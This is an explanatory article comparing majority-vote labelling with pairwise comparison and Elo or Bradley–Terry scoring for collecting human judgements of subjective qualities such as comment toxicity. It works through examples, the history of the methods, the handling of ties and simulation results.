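# Pairwise comparison with Elo scoring and majority-vote labelling as ways to collect human judgements of subjective content

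## What are the two methods, and what are they for?

Researchers and companies often need people to judge qualities that no instrument can measure, such as how toxic an online comment is, how violent a photograph looks, or which of two chatbot replies is better. They mostly ask paid online workers and use the answers to train or test software. The people who judge are called raters, and the things they judge are called items. Raters disagree, so somebody has to decide how to combine their answers.

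In majority-vote labelling, the usual method, several raters label each item separately and the item gets the most common label. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, counts 48 whose makers settled disagreements this way. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of how researchers turn human labels into "ground truth", describes majority voting as standard practice.

In pairwise comparison, a rater sees two items and, instead of labelling them, says which has more of the quality being judged, or that they are equal. A scoring rule then turns many such results into a number for each item. One popular rule is Elo, which comes from chess. An item's Elo score rises when it wins a comparison and falls when it loses, and the change is larger when the result is a surprise.

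### Five comments, three raters

Suppose a newspaper wants to find the toxic comments under an article about cycle lanes. Here are five invented ones:

- A: "Thanks, I learned something from this."
- B: "Did you even read the council's report?"
- C: "What a stupid argument."
- D: "You're an idiot, and so is anyone who agrees with you."
- E: "People like you should be driven out of town."

Ana, Ben and Chloe each read all five. The table shows how toxic each person finds them, on a scale from 0 to 10, and the level at which each starts to use the word "toxic". The newspaper sees only the resulting labels or comparisons, not these numbers.

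| Comment | Ana (toxic from 2) | Ben (toxic from 6) | Chloe (toxic from 8) | Votes for "toxic" | Comparisons won, of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| D | 7 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 10 |
| E | 9 | 8 | 9 | 3 | 11 |

Majority voting takes 15 judgements and labels D and E toxic. For pairwise comparison, the five comments make ten pairs, so the newspaper pays for 30 judgements if all three raters judge every pair. The raters agree on the order, except that Ben finds D worse than E and Chloe finds B worse than C. Every comment is compared with every other equally often, so counting wins is enough to rank them. Elo scoring becomes useful when raters have seen only some of the pairs, because a comment may then have been compared mostly with milder or more toxic ones.

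Suppose Chloe is replaced by Dev, who perceives the same toxicity in each comment but applies the label from 3 upwards. B and C each gain a second vote and are labelled toxic, but the comparisons do not change. Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev differ in how toxic a comment must be before they apply the label, which is called threshold diversity. It doesn't affect the comparisons because a rater choosing the worse of two comments doesn't use a threshold.

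The comparisons, however, show only that D ranks above C, not whether either is toxic. Five vile comments could produce the same ranking as five mild ones. The newspaper still has to choose a cut-off, the score above which a comment receives the label. It may also need an anchor, a comment whose absolute rating it already knows, to interpret the relative scores.

### What a right answer can mean

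Toxicity is a subjective construct, a quality that people define and perceive differently. *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues, 2023) gives the most explicit treatment of the two methods for such qualities. It models a rater's perception of an item as a weighted sum, θ = Σ Xₖωₖ, where each X is an observable feature of the item, such as the number of swear words, and each ω is the weight the rater gives that feature. One rater may give threats little weight and insults a lot. Because weights differ, the same comment has a different θ for each rater. The standard deviation of θ across raters is the comment's perception ambiguity.

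Perception ambiguity affects both methods, threshold diversity affects only labels, and comparison ambiguity affects only comparisons. Comparison ambiguity is the smallest perceived difference at which a rater can still put two items in order. If Chloe needs a gap of two points, she cannot separate B from C and will call them equal.

Narimanzadeh and colleagues treat the average perception in a population as the right answer to how toxic a comment is. They draw support from American obscenity law, citing *Roth v. United States* (1957), in which the Supreme Court held that obscenity should be judged by a hypothetical "average person" applying "contemporary community standards". On this view, the population's average judgement defines how toxic a comment is, rather than helping to discover a hidden fact about it, and a handful of raters is a small survey that estimates that average.

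The definition works only if the population's opinions cluster around one centre. If half the readers find a joke harmless and half find it hateful, the average matches neither group's view. Narimanzadeh and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but assume that the distribution of perceptions has a single peak because the average remains a useful target in applied systems.

Raters disagree a lot in real datasets. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports agreement for two well-known datasets using Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.27 for GoEmotions (texts labelled by emotion) and 0.46 for HateXplain (posts labelled for hate speech).

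Some of that is carelessness, but HateXplain can be used to look for other causes, because its raters also marked the words that justified their choice. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines posts on which raters split between "hateful" and "offensive". It measures how far two raters' marked words overlap, from 0 for no shared words to 1 for identical selections. The average overlap was 0.586 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.568 for pairs who chose the same label, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some pairs marked exactly the same words and still disagreed on the label. If raters had disagreed because they misread the post, their marked words should have overlapped less. The natural explanation is that raters have different thresholds for calling a post hateful, but they may also find the same word more or less offensive, and the marked words cannot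 separate those explanations.

### Random error, bias and the f1 score

Suppose the population's average perception of comment C is 4, with a standard deviation of 2. If the newspaper averages the perceptions of three random raters, it will typically be off by about 2/√3, or 1.2 points. With 12 raters the typical error falls to 0.6, and with 300 to 0.1. This random error depends on which raters the newspaper happens to ask, and it shrinks as the newspaper asks more.

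Now suppose the writer of comment C mentions being gay, and raters add 1.5 points for that on average. The newspaper does not want sexual orientation to count towards toxicity, but its estimate will still settle near 5.5, and using 300 raters will only make that wrong estimate more precise. This is bias, an error that pushes in one direction and remains however many raters take part. Narimanzadeh and colleagues cite evidence that crowdsourced toxicity labels go up with terms related to LGBTQ and race topics.

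Whether this counts as bias depends on what the ratings are for. If the newspaper had wanted to know what the population thinks, including its prejudices, 5.5 would be correct. Both methods are meant to estimate the population's average perception, so neither can remove a prejudice that is part of that average. Raters who do not resemble the population add another bias, which no scoring rule can correct either.

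To measure how well a set of labels matches the truth, researchers often use the f1 score. It combines precision, the share of positive labels that are right, with recall, the share of true positives that the labels catch:

f1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a survey of the whole population would put C, D and E above the cut-off. The three original raters labelled D and E, so their precision is 1, their recall is 2/3, and their f1 score is 0.8. A lazy rater who called all five comments toxic would have a precision of 3/5, a recall of 1, and an f1 score of 0.75. These scores are close, which is a reason for caution when small differences in f1 decide which method looks better. Calculating f1 also requires the true labels, which almost nobody knows for a subjective construct. Narimanzadeh and colleagues avoided this problem by simulating raters and items whose true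 values they had set.

### Where the methods come from

Pairwise measurement of opinion goes back to 1927, when the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, proposed that perceptions of the same thing fluctuate around a typical value. If two items are far apart, the fluctuations rarely reverse their order. If they are close, the order flips often. The share of judgements that favour one item therefore reveals the distance between them:

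S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here S₁ and S₂ are the positions of the two items on the scale, σ₁ and σ₂ are the sizes of their fluctuations, r is the correlation between those fluctuations, and x₁₂ is the point on the normal curve that corresponds to the share of judgements favouring the first item. If the fluctuations are uncorrelated and equal in size, and that size is used as the unit, the equation simplifies to S₁ − S₂ = 1.41 x₁₂. If 90 per cent of judges say that crime A is worse than crime B, the two are 1.81 units apart on the scale. If 55 per cent say that B is worse than C, the gap is 0.18 units.

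The crimes example comes from Thurstone's companion study, *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*. Thurstone gave 266 University of Chicago students all 171 pairs of 19 offences, from vagrancy to homicide, and had them underline the more serious in each pair, guessing if they had to. The aim was to measure seriousness "as judged", rather than by an objective standard. The resulting scale predicted, for example, that 83 per cent of the students would judge seduction more serious than forgery, and 82 per cent had done so. Other predictions missed by as much as 8 or 9 percentage points. The scale could also reverse the result of a direct vote. Although 56 per cent of the students thought homicide worse than rape, rape ranked higher on the scale once the comparisons with the other 17 offences were counted. Thurstone allowed that this might be due to unreliability in the data.

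Thurstone noted that using a single judgement from each of many people, instead of one person's repeated judgements, requires the further assumption that the group's perceptions form a normal curve. This assumption is safe only if prejudice for or against some element of the item has not split the group. That requirement is close to the single-peak condition of 2023.

In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the version that is now most widely used. In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that one item beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. The model uses a logistic curve, which is easier to work with than Thurstone's normal curve and gives nearly the same results. Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, devised a similar rating system for the United States Chess Federation, which adopted it in 1960. A player could update a rating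 after each game with a pocket calculator. The same system works unchanged for rating comments, with each judgement between two comments treated as a game.

One justification for majority voting dates from 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet proved that a majority is more likely to be right the more voters there are, provided that the voters are independent and each is right with the same probability, above one half. If each voter is right 70 per cent of the time, the majority is right 78 per cent of the time with three voters, 84 per cent with five and 92 per cent with eleven.

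Both conditions are doubtful for subjective labels. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), voters who never speak to each other can still err together because they share a language, concepts and evidence. Raters who follow the same instructions can err together too, so three matching labels from them are weaker evidence than three from independent raters. The theorem also needs a correct answer that exists before the vote, and a judgement of taste may have none. Under the entry's account, the correct answer can be a socially constructed fact if it predates the decision, so it can be defined as the population's average perception.

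Even then, the typical rater can be wrong more often than right. If 40 per cent of people perceive a comment's toxicity as a 9 and 60 per cent as a 3, the average is 5.4, so the comment is toxic with a cut-off of 5. If every rater uses that cut-off, each has only a 40 per cent chance of labelling it toxic. A majority of three has a 35 per cent chance, and adding more raters lowers it further. Comparisons do not easily avoid this problem, because a narrow win counts as much as a wide one. The comment would lose 60 per cent of its comparisons with one that everybody perceives as a 5, despite having a higher average.

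### Both methods in one project

Won, Steinert-Threlkeld and Joo (2017) used both majority voting and pairwise comparison in *Protest Activity Detection and Perceived Violence Estimation from Social Media Images*. They wanted software that could recognise a protest in a photograph and estimate how violent it looked, so they hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label 40,764 images.

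Whether a picture shows a protest, fire or police is close to a matter of fact. Two workers answered each such question, and a third decided if they disagreed. This left 11,659 protest images. The researchers regarded perceived violence as subjective and continuous, so they used pairwise comparison to measure it. They drew 58,295 random pairs, with each image appearing in ten, and asked ten workers which picture in each pair looked more violent. They then used the Bradley–Terry model to turn the answers into a score for every image.

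Workers compared fewer than one in a thousand of the 68 million possible pairs. With ten workers judging each pair, this still took 582,950 judgements, or 50 for each image, whereas a factual label needed two or three. To save money, the researchers had workers rate emotions one image at a time.

Won and colleagues' study allows a rough comparison of the two kinds of task. They split the workers at random into two groups and correlated the groups' scores. The correlation was 0.72 for violence, which workers judged in pairs. For emotions rated one image at a time, it was 0.57 for anger, 0.42 for fear and 0.36 for sadness, and the researchers suspected that workers had answered less consistently because they had no reference scale. But the correlation for happiness, also rated one image at a time, was 0.88. Some qualities are easier to see than others, and the researchers did not measure any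 quality both ways, so the study cannot show how much of the difference came from the method.

Anyone choosing between majority-vote labelling and pairwise comparison needs to know which errors each method removes, how many judgements it requires, how much it costs, and how far its results have meaning in absolute terms rather than only relative to other items.

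## How does Elo scoring turn comparisons into ratings?

Elo scoring gives every item the same starting score and then adjusts two scores after each comparison. The starting number is arbitrary, and projects have used 0, 1000, 1400 and 1500. When a rater compares items A and B, whose current scores are R_A and R_B, the first step is to work out A's expected score:

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

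Two items with equal scores each have an expected score of 0.5. The rater's answer then supplies the actual score, S_A, which is 1 if A wins, 0 if A loses and 0.5 if the rater calls the items equal. A's new score depends on the difference between the actual score and the expected one:

R_A′ = R_A + K(S_A − E_A)

K is a constant that caps how far one comparison can move a score. The same formula applied to B gives an equal change in the opposite direction.

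### Four comparisons by hand

Suppose the newspaper starts its five comments at 1400, sets K to 32 and collects four judgements, the last of which is a tie.

| Rater and pair | Result | Expected score of first comment | Points moved | Scores afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, D and C | D wins | 0.500 | 16.0 to D | D 1416.0, C 1384.0 |
| Ben, D and E | D wins | 0.523 | 15.3 to D | D 1431.3, E 1384.7 |
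| Chloe, E and C | E wins | 0.501 | 16.0 to E | E 1400.7, C 1368.0 |
| Chloe, B and C | Equal | 0.546 | 1.5 to C | B 1398.5, C 1369.5 |

D gains slightly less from its second win because it was already the favourite. B loses 1.5 points from the tie because it was 32 points ahead, so its expected score was above half. When the gap is wider, an unexpected result changes the ratings much more than an expected one. If D had been 400 points ahead of C, it would have gained 2.9 points from a win and lost 29.1 from a loss.

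In each comparison, one comment gains what the other loses, so the five scores always add up to 7000 and average 1400. Narimanzadeh and colleagues start all items at zero, so a positive score means an item is above the average of its pool.

### What the points mean

An item rated 100 points above another has an expected score of 0.64 against it. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91, or odds of ten to one. A tie counts as half a win, so an expected score of 0.64 could mean 64 wins and 36 losses in 100 comparisons, or 50 wins, 28 ties and 22 losses. Predictions depend only on the gaps between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would not change them.

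The gap between two comments' Elo ratings reflects how consistently raters pick one as more toxic than the other, so a 400-point lead does not mean that a comment is ten times as toxic. If nearly everybody agrees that a slightly rude comment is worse than a polite one, their ratings will end up far apart, although neither is very toxic.

A larger K moves scores faster but makes them noisier. Suppose a comment deserves a score 200 points above average, and raters compare it ten times with average comments. With K at 32, its score will typically rise about 70 points. *MedArena* (2026), which ranks chatbots by clinicians' preferences, uses a K of 4, which would raise the comment's score about 10 points. When scores have moved so little, every expected score is still close to 0.5, so Elo does little more than count wins. It barely adjusts for the strength of an item's opponents, even though that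 adjustment is the reason for using it.

### Why the order of comparisons matters

Suppose A and B both start at 1400, K is 32, and each wins once. If A wins first, the scores become 1416 and 1384. B's expected score is now 0.454, so its win earns 17.5 points, and A finishes on 1398.5 and B on 1401.5. If B wins first, the final scores are swapped, because the later win counts for more.

Giving recent games more weight is useful in chess, because players improve and decline, and their recent games are better evidence of their present strength. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* points out that AI models do not change between releases. Comments do not change either, so any effect of judging order on a comment's score is error.

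Three points may matter more than they seem to, because older results lose influence as new ones arrive. If two evenly matched items are compared repeatedly with K at 32, each result's influence on the gap between their ratings halves about every seven comparisons. After 1,000 comparisons, the gap depends almost entirely on the last 30 or so. With K at 1, the influence takes about 240 comparisons to halve.

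The gap therefore keeps fluctuating around its correct value, with a standard deviation of roughly √(174K) points, which is 13 points for K = 1, 75 for K = 32 and 105 for K = 64. An item that wins 51 per cent of its comparisons with another should lead it by only 7 points. The lead should be 35 points at 55 per cent and 70 points at 60 per cent. With K at 32, the standard deviation is larger than all three leads, and even the item that wins 60 per cent will finish behind in about one run in six.

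When Elo was becoming a common way to rank chatbots, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested in *Elo Uncovered* how the order of games affects the scores. They simulated 1,000 games between two models, with the better model winning each game with probability 0.51, 0.55 or 0.6, and tried K at 1, 8, 16, 32 and 64. They reshuffled the same results, starting both models at 1400 each time, and compared the scores from one order with the average over 100 orders. With one order, the weaker of two closely matched models often scored higher, and a high K made this worse. Averaging over 100 orders made the ranking more stable, and further shuffles helped little. They judged the scores stable when the better model's win probability was 0.6 or above.

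Human votes on replies to 400 prompts showed a similar pattern. One model in the Flan family beat another by 64 per cent to 36, and it ranked higher whatever the settings. Votes between two Dolly models split 51 to 49, and their ranking was volatile until Boubdir and colleagues averaged the scores over 100 orderings of the votes.

Averaging over orders removes only the noise that comes from order. In 1,000 games with a win probability of 0.51, the better model will lose more often than it wins about a quarter of the time, and reshuffling those games can't show that it is better. The 51–49 split between the Dolly models could also be chance. Some of the study's averages over 100 orders have error margins of less than a point, but those margins measure only the variation from shuffling, not how another group of voters would have judged.

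Boubdir and colleagues also simulated three models, A, B and C, in which A played B and B played C, but A never played C. In one case, A beat B 75 per cent of the time and B beat C 51 per cent of the time. With K at 1 and 100 match orders, B finished below C, with a rating of 1343 to C's 1361. In another case, A narrowly beat B and B easily beat C, but B finished above A, with 1454 to A's 1434. With K at 16 and 100 match orders, both rankings were correct.

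They attributed the errors to updates that were too slow, and the direction of the errors supports this explanation. B's score was too low when its other opponent was strong and too high when its other opponent was weak, as expected if the ratings still mostly reflected win counts. Averaging over more orders cannot fix this if each run starts afresh and stops after the same number of games.

### A step towards the Bradley–Terry model

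Both problems disappear if all the results go into one calculation. E_A is also the Bradley–Terry model's probability that A beats B, written in different units. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the whole set of results most probable. With those scores, each item's expected number of wins equals its actual number of wins. If A and B have each won once against each other, they get equal scores, whichever won first. If A has won two comparisons out of three, it leads by 120 points.

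Elo approaches the same answer one result at a time. Under the model, the log-probability of a single result is S_A ln E_A + (1 − S_A) ln(1 − E_A). If A's score rises by a small amount, this quantity changes at the rate

(ln 10 / 400) × (S_A − E_A)

The Elo update changes A's score in proportion to S_A − E_A, so it is a small step in the direction that makes the latest result more probable. *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* (2019) derives Elo as a case of stochastic gradient descent, the procedure that also trains neural networks, with K as the learning rate. *Modelling Competitive Sports* (2017) gives the batch version, which uses many results for each step.

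Assuming that the Bradley–Terry model is true, Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti (2024) found in *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* that, with a fixed K, an item's score keeps fluctuating and even its long-run average differs slightly from its true score. Both the fluctuations and this error shrink as K gets smaller. Ignoring an initial period and averaging the scores over many later comparisons gives a result close to the true score. Another option is to reduce K as the comparisons go on. In *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (2025), this produced much smoother scores, but errors in the predicted win rates took longer to disappear.

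A labelling project usually has all its comparisons before it needs any scores, so it can use each comparison more than once. Narimanzadeh and colleagues go through the whole set repeatedly, shuffling it before each pass and carrying the scores over, until the scores settle. Boubdir and colleagues' method resets the scores for every shuffle. Carrying them over is better when raters have compared each item only a few times, because repeated updates can move the scores far enough even with a small K. The last few comparisons still have extra influence on the final scores, so it makes sense to lower K towards the end or average the scores from the final passes.

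Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications*, instead fix the order of comparisons in advance. They used AI models in place of human raters to judge which of two requests to an AI assistant a particular person would find more harmful. A fixed order lets others reproduce the scores exactly, but a different order would have given slightly different scores. They also reduced the AI judgements on each pair to a majority vote before updating the scores, so a 3–2 split counted as much as a 5–0 split. Entering every judgement separately preserves that difference.

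Both methods have trouble when raters are unanimous. Ana, Ben and Chloe always put D and E above B and C, and B and C above A. The Bradley–Terry model then has no finite solution, because the results become more probable the further apart these groups' scores move. Repeated Elo passes do not settle either, since A loses every comparison and drops a little further on each pass. With few comparisons per item, some items will almost certainly win or lose all of them. The usual remedy is a small penalty on extreme scores. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) uses one, and also converts its Bradley–Terry scores to the Elo scale by multiplying them by 400/ln 10 and adding 1500, so a published "Elo score" may come from a calculation that never used the Elo update.

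### Which rating system to choose

Most direct tests of rating systems use votes on AI models. Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (*Ranking Unraveled*, 2024) compared four systems, including Elo, Bradley–Terry and Glicko, which is related to Elo but also tracks how uncertain each score is. One of their two datasets had 244,978 comparisons of 57 models from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people choose between two chatbots' replies. The other had 2,858 comparisons, spread evenly over 11 models. Michigan Engineering reports that Chatbot Arena switched from Elo to Bradley–Terry in December 2023.

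Daynauth and colleagues advise against Elo because its results depended heavily on K. With K set to 25, they averaged scores from the smaller dataset over 10,000 orders of the comparisons, then did it again, and the two averages ranked a pair of models differently. They recommend Bradley–Terry when raters have compared all items about equally often, and Glicko for large, uneven datasets.

Elo did better in their own tests than this advice suggests. On the uneven Chatbot Arena data, Elo predicted the number of wins in held-out comparisons best, with an f1 score of 0.90 against 0.88 for Glicko and 0.82 for Bradley–Terry. On the even dataset, all the systems scored 0.87 or 0.88. The rankings from Elo and Bradley–Terry were also very similar, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.95 in the two datasets. If two models swap places after 10,000 shuffles, they are probably too close for the data to separate.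 Bradley–Terry would give them a fixed order, but that order would not be very reliable.

The Bradley–Terry model is an approximation. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested it on eight datasets, including chess, tennis, Go and Chatbot Arena, and rejected it on all eight. Yet on six of them, Elo or a close relative predicted the next result better than more flexible models that allow for cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. They attribute this to flexible models having too many quantities to estimate when each player has played few games. The same reasoning favours simple scores for crowdsourced labelling, where raters may compare an item only 10 or 50 times.

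Tang, Wang and Jin warn that Elo can get the ranking wrong, even with unlimited data, if a project selects its pairs arbitrarily. With random pairs, Elo eventually finds the right ranking, provided that better items do at least as well as worse ones against every opponent. Bradley–Terry can also fail with arbitrary pairs, because Elo converges to the same solution.

Recent projects often calculate both Elo and Bradley–Terry ratings. *MedArena* did so because Bradley–Terry handles incomplete or unbalanced comparisons better, and *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) added Bradley–Terry because Elo depends on the order of the matches. When the set of comparisons is complete and the items don't change, fitting Bradley–Terry with a small penalty is the better default because it needs no K and no shuffling. Elo is more useful when the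 newspaper wants an updated score after each new comparison.

### How to count ties

The basic Bradley–Terry model allows only wins and losses, so a tie is commonly counted as half a win for each item, as in Elo. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), in which people compare computer games built by AI agents, treats "both bad" votes the same way. This is convenient, but it discards information about how good or bad the items are in absolute terms. For example, a newspaper that compared comments this way would record the same tie for two harmless comments as for two equally vile ones.

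Statisticians have built ties into the model itself since the 1960s. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) describes the main versions. In Rao and Kupper's model of 1967, a rater declares a tie when the perceived difference falls below a threshold, which is very close to the idea of comparison ambiguity. Davidson's model of 1970 makes the chance of a tie depend on the geometric mean of the two items' strengths. If π = 10^(R/400) is an item's strength, the chance that A wins, as given in *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026), is

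Rao–Kupper: π_A / (π_A + κπ_B)

Davidson: π_A / (π_A + π_B + ν√(π_Aπ_B))

The parameters κ and ν control how common ties are and are estimated from the data. If κ = 1 or ν = 0, there are no ties and the corresponding formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

The choice can change the gaps a great deal. Suppose raters compare two comments 100 times, and the first wins 40 times, loses 10 times and ties 50 times. Its lead depends on what happens to the ties:

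| Treatment of ties | Lead in Elo points |
|---|---|
| Half a win for each comment | 108 |
| Rao–Kupper model | 156 |
| Davidson model | 241 |
| Ignore them | 241 |

The first comment ranks higher in every row. But a newspaper that compares scores with a cut-off or an anchor needs to treat ties the same way throughout. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) ranks models with both half-wins and the Davidson model, which is a sensible check when ties are common.

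Researchers disagree about whether a tie shows that two items are close. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied three sets of votes on AI models in which 30 to 40 per cent were ties. They predicted each result from the scores so far, then updated the scores. Skipping the update after a tie made Elo's predictions 3.0 per cent more accurate in relative terms, and those of the three other rating systems they tested 0.5 to 1.1 per cent more accurate. Leaving out the same number of results at random did not help. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on very easy questions, but hardly more likely between models with similar scores. By contrast, Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, found that ties were concentrated in pairs of models where voters only weakly preferred one to the other.

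The finding that ties are weak evidence of closeness may not apply to comments. Voters on AI models compare two replies, but the scores belong to the models that wrote them, and two models of very different ability can both answer an easy question perfectly. The newspaper's raters compare the comments that receive the scores, so a tie is direct evidence that they see the two comments as similar. Discarding ties would make the gap between the comments look wider than the raters judged it to be.

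## When do comparisons reduce random error?

Replacing Chloe with Dev changed two labels and left every comparison unchanged. A real project draws its raters more or less at random, so the people running it need to know how often such differences between raters produce wrong labels, and how often comparisons are wrong for other reasons. The rater model of Narimanzadeh and colleagues lets us calculate both.

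### From a comment to an answer

In the model, a rater's perception of a comment is a weighted sum of its features. Ben might add 5 for the word "idiot" in comment D and 4 because the insult is aimed at everyone who agrees, giving a perceived toxicity of 9. To label D, he checks this total against his threshold of 6. To compare D with E, he also works out a total for E and picks the comment with the larger total.

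Narimanzadeh and colleagues assume that perceptions of a comment are normally distributed across the population, because a comment has many features. Clear instructions can narrow the distribution, for instance by telling raters to ignore the writer's race. But no instructions cover every feature, and some prejudices persist even after an explicit warning.

### Why thresholds affect only votes

Put the zero of the toxicity scale at the cut-off. Let μ be a comment's average perceived toxicity, σ its perception ambiguity, and τ the threshold diversity, meaning the standard deviation of raters' thresholds, which the model centres on the cut-off. A random rater perceives μ + σe₁ and has a threshold of τe₂, where e₁ and e₂ are independent draws from a standard normal curve. The rater votes "toxic" if the perception exceeds the threshold. The two sources of variation combine into a standard deviation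 of √(σ² + τ²), so

P("toxic") = Φ(μ / √(σ² + τ²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x.

In a comparison, the rater perceives μ₁ + σe₁ and μ₂ + σe₂ and picks the larger. If ties are not allowed,

P(first wins) = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / (σ√2))

The threshold has disappeared, and in its place comes a factor of √2, because two perceptions now vary instead of one.

If a comment sits 0.5 above the cut-off, σ is 0.5 and all raters share one threshold, each rater has an 84 per cent chance of labelling the comment correctly, and a majority vote of three raters is right 93 per cent of the time. If the raters' thresholds vary with a standard deviation of 1, these chances fall to 67 and 75 per cent. A majority vote of 13 raters is then right about 90 per cent of the time, which is still worse than three raters who share a threshold.

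For a random comment or pair, *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) supplies a convenient formula. A noisy comparison of two random items matches their true order with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation between the true difference and the perceived one. If the comments' average toxicities follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, ρ is 1/√(1 + σ²). The same reasoning works for votes, with ρ = 1/√(1 + σ² + τ²). With σ still at 0.5, the results are:

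| Threshold diversity τ | Majority of three right, comment at 0.5 | One vote right, random comment | One comparison right, random pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 85% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 86% | 80% | 85% |
| 1 | 75% | 73% | 85% |
| 2 | 64% | 64% | 85% |

A single comparison is therefore no more reliable than a single vote when raters share a threshold. Its advantage comes entirely from avoiding variation in raters' thresholds.

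The model treats a rater's perceptions of two comments as independent, but some people probably find everything more toxic than others do. Accounting for this would favour comparisons further, because such a rater votes "toxic" too often, just as one with a low threshold would, but this bias cancels when they compare two comments. Thurstone's equation allowed for this through the correlation r. Raters certainly use scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, individual raters' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale.

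### What the simulation found

Narimanzadeh and colleagues tested the two methods in a simulation with 512 items and 100 raters. The items' true values followed a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an item was truly positive if its value was above 0. For majority-vote labelling, three random raters voted on each item, for a total of 1,536 votes. For pairwise comparison, the researchers drew random pairs from the 130,816 possible ones, gave each pair to a rater, calculated Elo scores from the results and labelled an item positive if its final score was above zero.

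They set perception ambiguity, comparison ambiguity and threshold diversity to 0.5, then changed one at a time or replaced some raters with ones who answered at random. They tested bias separately. For each setting, they ran the simulation 25 times and averaged the difference between the two F1 scores.

As the formulas predict, the more the thresholds varied, the better comparisons did relative to votes. Comparisons outperformed votes even when both methods used the same number of tasks.

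Under perception ambiguity, the methods performed the same at equal numbers of tasks. To see why, suppose that raters could report exact numbers, either how toxic a comment is or how far one comment exceeds another. A reported difference has a variance of 2σ², twice that of a single perception, but it is evidence about two comments. With n answers spread evenly over N comments, the variance of each comment's estimated score is roughly

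- for single ratings, (σ² + τ²)N/n
- for differences, σ²N/n

Comparisons double both the noise and the coverage, so these effects cancel and the methods' variances differ only by τ². With σ at 2 and τ at 0.5, the ratio of the ratings' variance to the comparisons' variance is 4.25 to 4, so the methods are practically equal. At the simulation's default settings, the formula would give comparisons half the variance of ratings. But actual comparisons record only which item is ahead, and many random pairs are so unevenly matched that the result adds little information. This probably removes much of the remaining advantage.

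Random answering produced a similar pattern. If a share s of raters answer at random and the others are right with probability p, an answer is right with probability (1 − s)p + s/2, whether it is a vote or a comparison without ties. When 30 per cent of raters answer at random, accuracy falls from 85 per cent to about 75 per cent under either method. Narimanzadeh and colleagues tested shares of random raters up to 90 per cent and found that the two methods performed equally well with the same number of tasks.

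Comparisons make careless raters fairly easy to find. Narimanzadeh and colleagues suggest calculating the Elo scores without one rater's answers, then checking whether that rater tends to pick the higher-scored item, especially when the two scores are far apart. A rater who doesn't may be guessing. The check requires a good number of answers from each person, and it could also flag an attentive rater with unusual opinions.

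### Why some ties help

Narimanzadeh and colleagues found that the accuracy of comparisons improved as comparison ambiguity, which affects only comparisons, rose to 0.8, and fell only beyond that level. They attribute the improvement to ties, which move the two items' Elo scores closer together.

Under the simulation's assumptions, the share of random pairs that raters call equal can be worked out:

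| Comparison ambiguity | Pairs called equal | Most information one answer can carry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.00 bits |
| 0.5 | 25% | 1.56 bits |
| 0.8 | 39% | 1.58 bits |
| 2 | 79% | 0.94 bits |

An answer can carry the most information when its three outcomes are about equally common, which happens close to the value where accuracy peaked. At an ambiguity of 2, most answers are "equal" and a rater cannot reliably separate an item at the 16th percentile from one at the 84th. (The study gives the 3rd and 97th percentiles, but those items are almost 4 apart.)

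This benefit depends on raters using "equal" in the same way. In the simulation they do, because every rater has the same comparison ambiguity. Real raters may differ. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, one rater never declared a tie, another declared one in a quarter of comparisons, and those who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus. A tie option reintroduces a threshold that raters can disagree about, although a smaller one than the threshold for calling something toxic.

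### What happens with more judgements

Comparisons did better than majority voting under perception ambiguity and random answering once Narimanzadeh and colleagues added more of them. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they kept the votes at three per item while increasing the comparisons to 12 times the number of votes (18,432 comparisons against 1,536 votes).

They defend this by arguing that an equal number of tasks is the worst case for comparisons, because voting gains less from extra work. A large set of items also has far more possible pairs than a three-vote scheme has votes. But a newspaper that can afford 18,432 comparisons can instead afford 36 votes on each of 512 comments, and the extra votes would also reduce random error.

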